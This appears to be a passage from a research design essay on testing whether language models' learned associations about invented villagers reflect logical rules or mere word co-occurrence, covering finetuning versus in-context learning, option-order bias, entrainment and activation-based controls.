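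Cancellation is a problem in human research too. *An Assimilative Effect of Stimulus Co-Occurrence on Evaluation Despite Contrasting Relational Information* uses the example of Batman, who stops crime. People like Batman, but perhaps less than they would if his name didn't appear so often alongside crime. If knowing that he stops crime makes people like him much more, that could hide a small negative effect of the name appearing near crime.

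"If and only if" makes the denial valid, so q should be close to 1 for any model that interprets the phrase correctly. But the phrase appears mostly in mathematics and logic, so it may make the model treat the passage as an exercise. Some of the passages could use a plainer wording with the same meaning, such as "Blue cards go to the honest villagers and grey cards to everyone else". In a pilot, the researcher should ask the model outright whether Velbin is honest and keep only the wordings for which it answers correctly. The researcher should not drop names that the model gets wrong in the main experiment, because the remaining names would no longer be a random selection.

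### What the model already expects of strangers

The village with its equal halves may look like decoration, but without it the formula can find a co-occurrence effect in a perfect reasoner.

Suppose the trait is "cruel" and the model assumes that 10% of strangers are cruel. It rates people at 7 − 4 × (the probability that they are cruel), so its baseline for a stranger is 6.6. It has no associations at all. If it regards a face-down card as a 50% chance of blue, it gives these ratings:

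| Card | Probability of cruelty | Rating | D (fall from 6.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Face down | 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Grey | 0% | 7.0 | −0.4 |

The formula gives c = 1.6 and p = 2.0. Reasoning accounts for all of the 1.6, because learning that someone's cruelty depends on a coin toss is a reason to think worse of a person you had assumed was harmless.

If the model already accepts that half the village is cruel, its baseline is 5.0. The three values of D become 2, 0 and −2, so c is 0, as it should be. The researcher can check that the model accepts the premise by asking it how likely an unfamiliar villager is to be honest. An answer of 80% would mean the introduction had not worked.

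### Reading the passage and having learned it

When the passage is in the context, the model can use the rule and the card while it answers, so a large p for stated ratings is mostly evidence of reading comprehension. The more interesting case is a model that learned about Velbin by finetuning and answers without the passage in its context.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared in-context learning with finetuning on the same invented facts. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to name fictional celebrities from their descriptions. With all of the training sentences in its context, it was right nearly every time. After finetuning on sentences that put the name before the description, it was almost never right, even though it had only a few names to choose from. It always picked a name it had been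 trained to write after a description, regardless of which description the question gave.

In the card experiment, a word association test has the model write a name after a word. If every training sentence has "Velbin" before "honest", the model may have learned to produce the trait from the name but not the name from the trait, and the test would miss a strong association. The training documents therefore need to use both orders equally often for every card.

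Finetuning also did worse than context on most of the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues tested, including syllogisms. It did better than chance on some syllogisms. They think this may be because repeating the pattern of the training sentences happens to give the right answer. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could easily write "All X include Z" without making the logical inference.

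So p may well be small after finetuning, even for stated ratings. A small p would not show that valence is insensitive to logic, because the model may never have combined the rule with the card, leaving no conclusion for the valence to reflect. Comparing the two measures in the same finetuned model is more informative. If stated ratings follow the cards and association scores don't, the model drew the conclusion but its associations didn't reflect it.

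If neither measure follows the cards, the researcher can help the model draw the conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training text in context, write out what followed from it, and added those inferences to the finetuning data, which improved the results considerably. In the card experiment, this would change the pairings unless every version gained a similar sentence:

- "So Velbin is honest."
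- "So nobody can tell whether Velbin is honest."
- "So it is false that Velbin is honest."

These sentences are best used for names that the researcher doesn't test. *Latent learning* (2025) used this kind of split to study reversals. It trained a model on 20,000 facts and the reversed versions of 19,800 of them, then tested it on the remaining 200 reversals. Here, the documents could state the conclusion for 100 villagers and give only a rule and a card for 20 others. The model would then have seen many examples of how to use the cards, but no text stating the conclusion for the 20 villagers in the test.

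The documents can be plain, since Slocum and colleagues found that clarity and consistency mattered much more than realism. Counting the pairings is more important, because a language model asked to write varied documents about a dishonest villager will probably add words like "liar" that aren't in the rule. It also makes sense to start with invented villagers, because Jose and Stastny's finetuning shaped new associations much more predictably than it overrode old ones.

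The test should also vary whether the rule or the card comes first. These models process text from left to right, so what a model stores in its KV cache while processing "Velbin is honest" can reflect the card only if the card came earlier. If the association scores follow the cards only when the card comes first, the valence would depend on what the model could infer as it processed the name, much as people's attitudes to a newcomer depended on whether they already knew that the stranger was nasty.

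### Does the model use what it has learned?

Even an association score with a large p would show only that reasoning had shaped the valence. To test whether the model then uses the valence in its reasoning, the researcher can compare it with a belief of the same strength.

The test measures learned valence using villagers whose cards stayed face down. The text gives no evidence that these villagers are deceitful, so any negative valence comes from pairing them with the word "deceitful". The comparison villagers never appear next to a rule, and the text states only how likely they are to be deceitful.

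Statements can have more effect than repeated pairings, as Kurdi and Banaji found in people, so equal numbers of mentions would not make the two equally strong. The researcher has to adjust one of them until the ratings match.

The researcher can match the two effects by adjusting the stated probability. In the invented results, raising the stated chance that the trait applies from 50% to 100% moved the rating by 0.9 points. Suppose that with more documents, the face-down villagers end up 0.3 points below the baseline. A statement that Drosk has a two-in-three chance of being deceitful should have about the same effect, since it covers a third of the distance from 50% to 100%. If the model's ratings don't change in proportion to the stated probability, the researcher can try a few other values.

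Ratings are noisy, so if the researcher picks face-down villagers because their unusually low ratings match the comparison group's, some of those ratings will be low by chance, and the villagers will look less disliked when they are rated again. It's better to set the number of documents and the stated probability using one group of names, then confirm the match using another.

Both groups must also learn in the same way. Models reason much better from text in their context than from what they learned in finetuning, so a finetuned valence would be at a disadvantage against a statement in the context.

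#### A conclusion two steps away

The model learns that the harbour office hires only deceitful people, because its guards have to bluff smugglers, and that everyone it hires gets a house by the sea. The model then has to pick which of two villagers is about to get a house. A belief that Drosk is deceitful leads to the pleasant conclusion that Drosk will get one, whereas a bare link between the name and something bad favours the other villager.

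A learned valence might represent a villager as bad without representing deceit. A second version of the test therefore has the office hire "whoever has the worst character". A model that passes this version but fails the one with "deceitful" would be using the valence as a premise even though it no longer represents the trait that produced the valence.

The researcher also needs to know that the model can make two-step inferences. If the office hires left-handed people and the model can't work out that the left-handed villager gets a house, its failure with Drosk is weak evidence about valence. The wrong answers should be as familiar to the model as the right one. Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from statements that were true of something else in the training text, so that a model couldn't choose correctly just by recognizing words it had seen before.

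#### A choice with two goals

For the choice, the user wants either someone to look after a club's takings or someone to bluff at cards. The outcome is the choice margin for the villager in question over an unknown one. Here are some invented results for two villagers with the same stated rating:

| Source of the valence | Looking after money | Bluffing at cards | Part that depends on the goal | Part that doesn't |
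|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | −0.5 | +0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Pairing alone | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

Half the difference between the two margins measures the part of the effect that depends on the goal, and their average measures the part that doesn't. The stated belief counts against the villager in one job and in favour of the same villager in the other, while the learned valence counts against its villager in both. A margin of −0.35 lowers an even chance of being picked to about 41%, which would be a serious bias in a hiring tool even though it involves no reasoning about the job.

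If the model's stated ratings of the face-down villagers never change, however many documents the researcher adds, there is no change in ratings to match. The researcher can match on association scores instead, and test whether an association that doesn't show up in the ratings still affects whom the model picks.

### Controls

The names have to be new because "Ibbonif" is in the abstract of the original study, so a current model has probably been trained on text about the experiment and may recognise it. Lampinen and colleagues generated nonsense words of four or five letters from sounds that are plausible in English, then confirmed that the model did no better than chance before it was trained on the text. The same check would work for the villagers. Some names will still sound nicer than others. Two traits and three cards give six versions of each passage, so finetuning six copies of the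 model would balance this out by letting every name appear once in each version.

Swapping the options half the time and averaging the results, the usual remedy for option-order bias, can hide the bias. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas and collected 40 answers to each. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times with the options in one order and all 20 times in the other, so its average was exactly 50%, the same as a balanced model's.

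Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model's most common letter stays the same after the swap. For Opus, this happened on 61% of the dilemmas when they used Anthropic's subscription command-line tool and on 22% when they enabled reasoning. An indifferent model would keep the same letter on about a third of the dilemmas by chance. With 20 answers in each order, "A" and "B" each have a 0.412 chance of a majority, so the chance of the same majority in both orders is 2 × 0.412², or 0.34.

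Averaging choice margins over both option orders can recover a preference that the model's answers don't show. Suppose a model favours Velbin by 0.4 and the letter B by 3. Velbin's margin is 3.4 as option B and −2.6 as option A, so the model answers "B" both times. The average of the two margins is 0.4, as long as the preferences for the letter and the villager add together. If a commercial model doesn't supply probabilities, the researcher can only count the letters it chooses.

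Repetition can imitate a co-occurrence effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give a higher probability to words that are already in their context, even random ones. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as

log P(word | text and question) − log P(word | question alone)

If the test asked the model to complete "Velbin is" with either "honest" or "deceitful", the word in the rule would become more likely by the same amount whatever the card showed, and the formula would count that increase in c. The word list should therefore exclude any word that appears in the passages. A control passage could also mention honesty just as often without connecting it to Velbin, for instance on a sign at the edge of the village. Any shift this passage causes comes from the word alone.

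Word frequency also matters, since a model is more likely to write "honest" than "deceitful" about almost anyone. Using several pairs of opposites and comparing each word only with its own baseline corrects for most of this. Colours need similar treatment because "grey" has gloomy associations. Swapping the roles of the two colours is safer than asking people or models whether "grey" is neutral, because a word can pass that check and still have a valence, like the verbs Apsel and Jones used.

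The blue card also has an advantage because the rule contains the word "blue". *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' errors on conditional rules fit matching bias, a tendency to focus on words in the rule. A model might therefore respond to the blue card because it matches the rule, without working out what follows. Half of the rules could instead say "if and only if the card is not grey". The grey card would then match the rule but imply that the trait is absent, while the blue card would imply that the trait is present without matching the rule.

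The last control requires access to the model's activations. Researchers could build a valence direction, as in the zone experiments, and check whether the activations for "Velbin" have moved along it after learning. They could then remove that component and see whether c falls, using random directions and meaningful directions unrelated to valence as controls, as in those experiments. The supplied passages already keep the text fixed, since the model writes nothing before the test.

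In finetuned models, a shift along the direction is weak evidence unless it differs between names. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic biases a model's activations towards that topic. A model trained on thousands of documents about deceit might therefore shift towards "unpleasant" whatever it reads. Mixing in unrelated text reduces the bias but can change how well the model learns the claims. Comparing villagers paired with "honest" to villagers paired with "deceitful" in the same model avoids the problem, because any general shift affects both groups.

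### What different results would mean

In the table, "inference" means p is much larger than c, and "pairing" means the reverse. The third column refers to villagers whose cards stayed face down, except in the first row, where it refers to those whose cards settled the matter.

| Stated ratings | Association scores | Conclusions and choices | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Inference | Change with the goal | The valence behaves like a belief |
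| Inference | Pairing | No effect | The association exists but doesn't reach beyond word lists |
| Inference | Pairing | Same shift whatever the goal | The association biases choices without serving as a reason |
| Inference | Pairing | Change with the goal | The pairing has given the model a premise that its ratings don't reveal |
| Both | Both | Partly change with the goal | The valence is partly associative, and the sizes of c and p matter more than a label |
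| Pairing | Pairing | Any | The model may not have understood the rule, so check its answers to direct questions |
| Respond to blue, but not to grey | Same | Any | The model takes in affirmation and misses denial |
| Inference in context, pairing after finetuning | Same | Weaker after finetuning | The model can reason from the text but did not store the conclusion |
| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | The learning was too weak, or neutral answers and fixed letters are hiding an effect |

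The fourth row would be the most surprising result. The model would rate a face-down villager as no worse than anyone else, yet keep that villager away from the money and recommend them for bluffing. Before accepting this result, the researcher should rule out a simpler explanation, that the words "deceitful" and "bluff" go together and "deceitful" and "money" don't. The house by the sea tests this better than the card game does, because houses have no particular connection with deceit. If the model also gave the face-down villager the house, that would be hard to explain unless it had treated an unsupported pairing as a fact.
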